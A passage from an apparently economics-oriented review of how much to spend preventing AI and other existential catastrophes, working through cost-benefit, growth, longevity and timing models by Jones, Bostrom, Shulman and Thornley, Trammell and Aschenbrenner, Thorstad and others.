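Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and ask only whether a package of precautions would pass the tests that US agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Their calculation has five steps:

1. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
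2. A package costing less than $400 billion would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. At least five in nine people die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate that agencies were told to use, leaves $646 billion.

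The benefits therefore exceed the costs by about 60%, and around 80% of them go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. If the cut is that large, a life is valued at $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The second step is the weak one. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match what we know of our own, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment only restates the claim. The package is also mostly about pandemics, and allots at most $10 billion over the decade to AI safety and governance. On the same conservative assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. It therefore takes very little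 evidence to justify a budget of a billion dollars a year, but a lot to justify Jones's hundreds of billions.

Shulman and Thornley avoid the usual argument from longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. On that argument, losing all future generations would be such a great moral loss that governments should accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. They might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never come out. Voters would not tolerate this for long. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't require such sacrifices, because it is based on what people will pay for their own safety.

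But that moderation depends on the risk being small. At a risk of 10%, the expected loss is more than people earn in a decade. The method no longer works at that level, because the extra pay workers demand for taking tiny risks is a poor guide to what they could pay to avoid large ones.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that going beyond cost-benefit analysis would reduce risk only a little more, because earlier safeguards leave less risk for later ones to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If one safeguard halves the first chance and another halves the second, whichever is adopted first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and the other removes only 0.25. Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons when assessing projects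 that people alive today would not buy for their own protection, such as refuges for rebuilding civilization. Five dollars a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion annually.

### Paying for certain safety

Growiec and Prettner reach much larger numbers by asking a different question. They imagine a benevolent planner in a world where AI has taken over economic decisions and consumption grows by 30% a year. The planner can give up a fixed share of consumption in every future year to guarantee that the AI stays aligned with human interests. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

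The formula behind this result is short. Let k be the share given up, p the chance of extinction, C₀ present consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, g the growth rate and ρ the discount rate. The planner is indifferent when

−ln(1 − k) = p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ)

Here g/ρ is 10. The published figures imply that ln C₀ is about 10.8, so the right side is 2.08 and k is 87.5%. This sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds, because at 30% growth, people who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would return to today's level in about seven years.

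A value of 10.8 for ln C₀ means that people now consume about 47,000 times what they need to stay alive. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would cost one dollar a year. If present consumption were 50 times subsistence, the planner would give up 75%, so this result holds up fairly well. The extinction risk the planner would accept is more sensitive to this ratio. With a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would reject such an AI if its immediate extinction risk were above 0.28%. With consumption at 50 times subsistence, that limit rises to about 9%, because people then have much more to gain from getting richer.

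Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". The planner in their model would pay at least 10% of consumption a year to eliminate even a roughly 1% chance of catastrophe. But no available measure provides complete safety. Their figures put an upper limit on what perfect protection could be worth and don't show whether spending another billion dollars would reduce the risk.

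### What people spend now

The spending totals that economists cite are old. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Growiec and Prettner cite about $50 million for 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment worldwide in 2022, though they say the number of people has surely risen since. Spending in 2026 is probably much higher, but any total depends on how much of AI companies' work on reliability and misuse counts as protection against catastrophe.

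Spending to prevent AI catastrophe is still far below the levels Jones argues for. In August 2025 Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or $100 billion a year. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's later view that the figure should be at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion. Even if spending had grown twentyfold since 2020, it would be about $1 billion, a hundredth of the smaller figure.

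Probably no one could spend $100 billion a year well at short notice. At $1 million per researcher, including computing, it would pay for 100,000 people, or 250 times the 2022 workforce. A participant in the online discussion *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (three "ooms", or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand) objected that Jones's summary leaves out how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The participant also worried about what a "tsunami of money" would do in a field where many people already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

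This is a good reason to increase research budgets in stages and see what the money buys. It is a weaker reason to keep the total cost of precautions low, because slower development would reduce income without requiring more researchers. Jones's slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, among possible strategies.

### Who pays

Jones's model has a single representative person who pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit. In reality, each government pays separately and all countries share the benefit. Suppose the programme in the worked case costs 2% of world income, and each country's contribution lowers the risk in proportion to its size. A country with a quarter of world income would pay 0.2 units per head to lower the risk by 0.125 percentage points, which is worth 0.15 units per head to its own people. Considering only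 their benefit, it should pay nothing, even though the programme's benefit to the world is three times its cost. Only a country with more than a third of world income would contribute without a promise from the others.

Asteroid defense shows this pattern, even though it is cheap and popular. By Chevalier's estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. AI is a harder case because development also brings profits. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrained its own companies, other countries might take more risks to catch up, which would undo part of the benefit. Paying for research that everyone can use avoids that danger, but others still have an incentive to leave the funding to whoever cares most.

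Shulman and Thornley are more hopeful about countries sharing the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their conservative figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Each country's contribution brings in contributions from the others, so a country can gain from joining even when it would lose by acting alone.

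The same problem exists between companies. Gilson reports that Jones describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that the race will go on without it and that it may be safer than its rivals. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would raise money in proportion to the activity that creates the danger, and would make racing somewhat more expensive. A tax in only one country could push computing abroad, so it too would work better if several governments adopted it together.

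## How much AI risk to accept for growth and longer lives

Caution about AI can lead to deaths as well as lost wealth, because the technology that might kill everyone might also make people much richer or cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. Several authors have asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept for these benefits, and their answers range from zero to about 97%.

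### Jones's gamble

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g while it runs and has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. People decide how many years, T, to run it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. People who survive then keep the higher consumption c forever, so they choose T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c)

The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the utility of a year of life, with death set at zero. One more year of AI adds g to consumption and puts everything at risk with probability δ. People should therefore keep the AI running as long as

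δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The working paper (Jones, 2023) puts v at about 6 for the average American. A statistical life worth $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, comes to $250,000 a year, while consumption per person is about $40,000.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. People should then run the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long that takes depends on their coefficient of risk aversion, γ:

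| Risk aversion γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so nobody in the table should turn the AI on. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up", so the 33% shows how the model behaves and is not an estimate of the risk people should accept.

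Poorer people should accept more risk. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, so she would start the AI at any yearly risk up to 4%.

The model also assumes that nobody gets richer without AI. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is not running. With almost logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from 31% to 14%. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause is worthwhile only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Otherwise, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the gain in safety.

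### Why extra consumption stops helping

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. Jones sets the utility of present American consumption at 6. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of its present level. Infinite consumption could raise utility only from 6 to 7, so no increase in consumption can justify a risk above 1/7, or 14%. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the limit is about 8%.

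These functions also show how much richer people would have to become, permanently, to justify a single gamble with everyone's life:

| Chance of extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times as rich | 1.06 times | 1.07 times |
| 5% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 3 times | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 4.5 times | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

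The three columns differ little for a 1% risk, the size used in the worked case. The choice of utility curve matters a great deal only when the risk is large and the promised wealth is far beyond anything people have experienced. No one has data on how much people would enjoy being fifty times richer, so the 33% depends on extending a curve well past the evidence for it.

### Why longer lives change the answer

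Jones finds that people with γ of 2 or 3 would accept a much larger extinction risk from AI if it also reduced ordinary mortality. Extra consumption improves years that people would have lived anyway, and each improvement is worth less than the last. Medical progress adds years of life, which Jones describes as being "in the same units" as extinction risk, so someone who expects to die of cancer or heart disease can compare that risk directly with the risk of extinction.

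A simplified version of Jones's longer model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year, discounts the future by 1% a year and expects 2% growth without AI. The largest one-time risk of extinction she should accept is:

| What AI brings if it is safe | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Infinite consumption at once | Anything short of certainty | 7% | 3% |
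| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 59% | 29% | 27% |

With γ = 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight people give the unborn. If births continue at the same rate, longer lives mean more people alive at any time, which someone who counts everyone equally will value. But if the planet can support only a fixed number of people, each person who lives longer takes the place of someone who would have been born. The total years lived then stay the same, so longer lives lose most of their benefit for someone who gives those potential people equal weight.

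### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine changes radically.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

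(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% is easy to misread, because it applies only when the alternative is never. A patient who should accept a dangerous operation over no operation may still do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Waiting t years gives an expected number of life-years of

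(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

where P(t) is the chance that a launch at time t kills everyone. The first term counts the years people live while they wait, and the second counts the years after the launch for those who are still alive. The total is highest when people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting another year is no longer worthwhile once the risk falls below 19%, because ordinary deaths during that year would outweigh the extra safety.

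Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year. The second is that life after a successful launch might be twice as good. The third is a concave utility function over years of life, with a coefficient of 0.26 taken from research in health economics. With the same 10% rate of safety progress, the formulas give:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Launch risk now 20% | Launch risk now 50% |
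|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Wait 8 months, launch at 19% | Wait 9 years, launch at 19% |
| Discounting at 3% | Wait 2.6 years, launch at 15% | Wait 11 years, launch at 15% |
| Life twice as good afterwards | Launch now, at 20% | Wait 7 years, launch at 25% |
| Concave utility | Wait 1 year, launch at 18% | Wait 8 years, launch at 21% |

Discounting favors delay because most of the promised years are far in the future. A better life afterwards favors speed, but only up to a point. Even if life became infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk should wait about three and a half years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Concave utility makes people slightly more careful. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93%.

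Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and slow after that. The best plan in many of the scenarios is therefore to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If people can test the system during the pause, they should deploy it early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

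The formula also implies that the smaller the risk, the faster research must reduce it for waiting to be worthwhile. At a 10% risk of extinction, waiting is worthwhile only if research reduces the risk by at least a fifth a year. At 1%, the required reduction is about nine tenths a year, because a 1% chance of death is no worse than about five months of ordinary mortality.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. On the first row's assumptions, someone with ten years left to live should favor launching at a risk of 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time left.

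### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to leaving out future generations, and points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism. Leaving them out greatly shortens the recommended wait. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival doesn't count ordinary deaths as a cost of waiting, since new generations replace the old. The cost is instead the annual chance h that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. If research removes a fraction r of the risk from AI each year, the launch should come when that risk has fallen to h/(h + r). With h at 0.1% and r at 10%, that level is just under 1%. Starting from a 20% risk, humanity should wait about 29 years to reach it, compared with eight months if only people now alive count.

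Many people now alive care about what happens after they die. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström notes that this covers only concern for people who already exist. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

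Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery analogy makes this omission conspicuous, since surgeons need a patient's permission even when the operation would raise her life expectancy. Bostrom also notes that x could stand for the expected share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would count as worthwhile under the same calculation if the other 4% went on to live 1,400 years. Few people would think a higher average life expectancy justified this.

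The model also assumes that superintelligence would cure aging soon after the launch and that everyone would get the treatment. The limit on acceptable risk stays substantial even if these benefits are unlikely. It would be 77% if a successful launch had only a 10% chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, and 25% if the chance were 1%. A more serious problem is that aging might be curable without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine brought the death rate down to the same level first, people who cared only about the length of their lives would have no reason to accept any risk. The model leaves out futures worse than death, which would count against launching.

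Bostrom acknowledges many of these limits. He sets aside the impersonal perspective, which includes people who might exist in the future, and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." He also warns that a pause could go wrong, for example by driving development into secret military programs or becoming permanent. Häggström calls the disclaimer a "deniability clause" and worries that policymakers will take the conclusion literally. Studying one moral perspective in isolation is legitimate, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is practical advice, and the analysis supports it only for someone who gives future people almost no weight.

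### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that technological stagnation is safe only if existing technology is safe. They argue that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." They are replying to the idea that concern for the far future might require humanity to stop developing dangerous technology altogether.

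Like Gan, they separate state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. If all risk is state risk, faster progress along the same path can only help. A dangerous stage that lasts a century with a hazard of 0.1% a year has a cumulative hazard of 10%, and moving through it twice as fast cuts that to 5%. If progress stops during that stage, catastrophe is eventually certain.

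This helps only if later stages are safer, and wealth is a reason to expect that. The 2024 version of the paper models a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the planner accepts new risks. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve after an economist who proposed a similar one for inequality. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the planner never gives up enough consumption to make the total hazard finite.

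In the illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard is now about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If an AI produced the jump but carried an extinction risk of more than about 1.1%, it would make survival less likely.

Transition risk complicates the argument. If each invention carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, as in Jones's model, speed makes no difference to the total. If doing several risky things at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another, speed adds risk. A small example combines both dangers. Suppose the world must complete what would take a century at today's pace before it is safe. Existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, and new development carries 0.05% a year at today's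 pace, rising with the square of the speed. At s times today's pace, the total hazard is

(100/s) × (0.1% + 0.05% × s²) = 10%/s + 5% × s

The total risk is 22.5% at half of today's pace, 15% at today's pace and 18.3% at three times today's pace. The safest pace is about 1.4 times today's, where the total risk is 14.1%. But if new development carried a risk of 0.2% a year at today's pace, the safest pace would be only 0.7 times today's.

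The safest rate can therefore be positive but slower than the present one. The business newsletter 2PM overlooks this in *Strategy* (2026). It quotes the latest version's statement that the risk-minimizing rate stays positive as long as any state risk exists, and concludes that slowing down usually makes civilization less safe. The result rules out stopping forever when existing technology is dangerous, but it doesn't show that today's pace is too slow.

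Acceleration can raise the total risk under several conditions:

- Risk rises more than in proportion to speed. Once the planner is already paying for safety, the increase has to be steeper before acceleration does harm, because faster progress also prompts more precautions.
- Dangerous technologies speed up and protective ones do not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and accelerating everything else reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.
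- Governments fail badly, and for a long time, to buy safety as people get richer.

All three conditions could hold for AI. Companies can speed up AI without speeding up biosecurity or diplomacy as much. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that market structure and institutions affect how developers divide resources between speed and safety. A model in which one planner balances consumption against survival describes competing laboratories poorly.

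According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology itself. The 2024 version answers this objection by making the hazard rise with technology as well. But it still assumes that people can always buy more safety by giving up consumption, which may not be true of an AI that nobody knows how to control.

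In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth helps largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They therefore favor regulating risky technologies with well-targeted measures that do little to slow general progress. A delay aimed only at the most dangerous AI systems might qualify, but a general slowdown in research would not.

### Whose lives and which curve

| | Whose lives count | Utility curve | Main result |
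|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Present and future people, with discounting | Over consumption, γ from 1 to 3 | Wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2 or more, but longer lives can justify a lot |
| Bostrom | People now alive | Over years of life, coefficient about 0.26 | Launch after a short delay, often at a high risk |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Everyone who could live if humanity survives, when they judge acceleration | Over consumption, γ above 1 for the planner who sets safety policy | Some growth is safer than none |

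A high γ has opposite effects in two of these models. In Jones's model, it makes people refuse to gamble their lives for wealth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, the same reluctance leads people to buy safety rather than more goods once they are rich, so growth eventually makes the world safer.

Jones and Bostrom disagree less than they appear to. Their numbers differ mainly because they expect different increases in how long people live. In the simplified version of Jones's model, with γ still at 2, a person who faces Bostrom's death rates (1/40 before AI and 1/1,400 after it) should accept an extinction risk of up to 72%, compared with about 6% for growth alone.

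The disagreement with longtermists is about whose lives count, and better medical forecasts would not settle it. About 2.5% of people now alive would die during each year that superintelligence is delayed, which is the main concern for someone who counts only those people. Someone who wants humanity to last would instead weigh the added risk of some other catastrophe, perhaps 0.1% per year of delay, and can therefore favor delaying superintelligence for decades while speeding up most other technologies.

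## Dividing resources among several risks and over time

Protection against AI is worth less to people who are likely to die of something else. A government that faces AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war therefore can't set the right budget for each risk by studying that risk in isolation. Spending on one risk changes the value of surviving the others and the income left for reducing them. The government also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save.

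### Independent extinction risks

Suppose two independent risks each have a 50% chance of causing extinction. The probability of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Removing one risk raises this to 50%, and removing the other raises it to 100%. The second removal adds 50 percentage points, twice as much as the first, because removing one risk doesn't help if the other causes extinction. By contrast, safeguards against the same danger reduce one another's value, as in Shulman and Thornley's pathogen example.

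In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) work out how to divide a fixed budget among independent risks. If s is the chance of surviving a risk at the current level of spending, and another dollar raises that chance by a, then the dollar multiplies the chance of surviving all the risks by 1 + a/s. It therefore does the most good where a/s is highest. The best plan is to spend on that risk until its ratio matches the next highest, and then fund both.

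Suppose people have a 50% chance of surviving one risk and a 60% chance of surviving another, and $100 million would raise either chance by 20 points. The best plan is to spend $75 million on the first risk and $25 million on the second, which brings both chances to 65%. The chance of surviving both then rises from 30% to 42.25%. An even split would raise it to 42%, so a rough division can do nearly as well.

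The rule can favor a small increase in the chance of surviving one catastrophe over a much larger increase for another. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the second to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. Participants correctly gave more to the risks that money could easily reduce, but they divided the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive.

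The mistake matters much less when every risk is small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga compared a risk that people have a 90% chance of surviving with one they have a 99% chance of surviving. A small reduction in the first adds only 10% more to the overall chance of survival than an equal reduction in the second. With two risks of 1%, the size of the risk in the worked case, removing one adds 0.99 percentage points to the chance of survival and removing both adds 1.99. People can then buy the cheapest reductions first. The interaction between risks matters mainly to those who think extinction is quite likely.

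### Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes

Paying for one project also leaves people poorer when they pay for the next. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can make it wrong to fund every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes are each certain to halve later consumption unless averted. People can avert either one by giving up 35% of their consumption both today and later. Their utility from consumption c is −1/c (CRRA utility with γ = 2), and they don't discount the future.

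| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes the usual test, because people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remained, and doing so costs only 35%. But once they have given up 40% to avert the first, they would give up only a third of what is left to avert the second, which is less than the cost. The best plan is therefore to avert one and accept the other.

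Martin and Pindyck's full model has many kinds of catastrophe, which arrive at random and can recur. Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to eliminate one kind, and let τ be the share that eliminating it would cost. Define

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

People should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

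Martin and Pindyck summarize this as "benefits add, costs multiply." In one example with γ = 2, eliminating the first catastrophe costs a third of consumption and has a benefit worth half of consumption. Eliminating either of two others costs a fifth and has a benefit worth three eighths. The best choice is to eliminate the second and third but not the first, which gives a value of 1.41 in the formula, compared with 1.37 for all three and 1.33 for the first alone. The first is still the best single project, so a government that started with it would end up with the wrong set.

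Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose eliminating each of many catastrophes costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. People should eliminate only 17 of them if γ is 2, and only six if γ is 4. With logarithmic utility, they should fund every project whose benefit exceeds its cost.

People survive these catastrophes, unlike extinction, but have less to consume. In the two-period example, a second catastrophe makes people poorer, which raises the share they would pay to avert the first from 33% to 40%. A second extinction risk would lower that share, because money spent averting the first achieves nothing if the second kills people anyway. The other half of the argument also applies to extinction, because paying for protection against it makes people poorer too.

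Neither effect is large for cheap programmes. Suppose people faced ten independent risks like the one in the worked case and could halve each for 2% of income. With γ = 2, the loss from paying for a programme would rise from 0.204 units for the first to 0.245 for the tenth, because paying for the earlier programmes would have left people poorer. The benefit would rise from 0.55 units to 0.57, because people would be more likely to survive the other risks. All ten would be worth funding. Martin and Pindyck's warning matters more when several programmes would each cost a tenth of income or more.

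### The value of one safer century

Protecting people this century is worth more if later centuries will be safe. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, presented a simple model in which the value of reducing the risk is large but not overwhelming. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* develops it into an argument that pessimists about extinction have less reason to prevent it than they think:

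1. Each century that people survive is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Let V be the expected value of the whole future.
2. People survive this century with probability 1 − r. If they do, they gain v and face the same prospect again, so V = (1 − r)(v + V).
3. Solving for V gives v(1 − r)/r. Surviving this century is therefore worth v + V = v/r.
4. Removing this century's risk prevents a loss of v/r that had a probability of r. The gain is r × v/r = v.

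| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 1 century |
| 2% | 50 centuries | 1 century |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 1 century |

A higher risk makes catastrophe more likely this century but also shortens the future that people would lose. These effects cancel exactly when the risk is cut by a given proportion, but a cut of one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk starts at 2% and a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%.

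Relaxing the assumptions raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If people could cut the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century, the gain would be only five ninths of the value of one century. If the values of successive centuries grew in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on, removing this century's 20% risk would be worth five times the value of the present century.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more important than problems such as global poverty. A century of life for everyone is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today may justify some precautions. The worked example counts only these benefits.

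### The time of perils

The constant-risk result no longer holds if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. This idea, often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

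The first term is never worth more than one century. The second is the added chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. If r is 20% and people cut this century's risk by a tenth, the gain in centuries is:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
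| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The gain is enormous only if the danger is short and later centuries are very safe. In that case, pessimism can again be a reason to spend more, because the second term grows with r until r reaches 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. That threshold is 50% for a danger lasting two centuries and 10% for one lasting ten.

Thorstad finds the usual arguments for the hypothesis weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how that would cut the risk a thousandfold. People might buy more safety as they get richer, as in the growth models, but safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them toward it. Settling other planets would protect people from natural disasters, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only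 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. Engineered diseases and hostile AI could probably reach a settlement on Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the danger, for instance by giving control of civilization to a single entity that can manage every other risk. If that happened soon, the perilous period could be very short, and AI safety work would be exceptionally valuable. It is hard to know how likely this is, and such a powerful entity could itself become a permanent danger.

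The assumption that risk stays constant also needs defending. A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of the argument, pointed out that even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century leaves almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years. Engineers have made aircraft and satellites far more reliable than early designs, so a large fall in risk is not absurd.

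Someone who is unsure should also average over the possibilities. If she gives a 10% probability to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone makes the reduction in the table worth 16 centuries. Thorstad would have to show that this hypothesis is very improbable to defeat the case for an enormous value, and showing that the arguments for it are weak is not enough.

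### Spending now or later

A fund that wants to reduce one particular danger can spend its money today or invest it. Waiting a year is better if

return on savings + improvement in knowledge > chance that the money comes too late + loss from starting late

All four are yearly rates, and the sum is approximate. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and better knowledge lets each dollar achieve 5% more every year. If starting late does no other harm, the fund should wait as long as the chance of missing the decisive period is below about 9% a year. At that rate, the period has a 50% chance of arriving within seven years. Money can also come too late because the danger has passed harmlessly, in which case the fund can spend it on something else.

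Estimates for AI fall on both sides of seven years. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. A fund that is unsure when it will arrive has good reason to spend something every year, particularly if the first projects it pays for are better than the last ones.

The loss from starting late depends on the kind of work. Ord described five considerations in an analysis from 2014:

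- Nearsightedness: people understand a danger better when it is close, so early work is more likely to be misdirected.
- Course setting: it is easier to change the direction of a field before it becomes large.
- Self-improvement: skills learned early remain useful for years and need little upkeep.
- Growth: early work can attract more people and money.
- Serial depth: some research has to happen in sequence, because each stage depends on the last.

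The first consideration favors waiting, and the other four favor starting early. Serial depth, the number of stages that must be done one after another, limits how much saved money can help. If a solution requires four successive stages of eighteen months each, it will take six years, so a large fund that starts spending three years before the danger will be too late. Ord recommended spending more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth. Work on the details of a particular system can wait until the system exists, but the people who will do that work need to be trained beforehand.

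### Computing power for safety research

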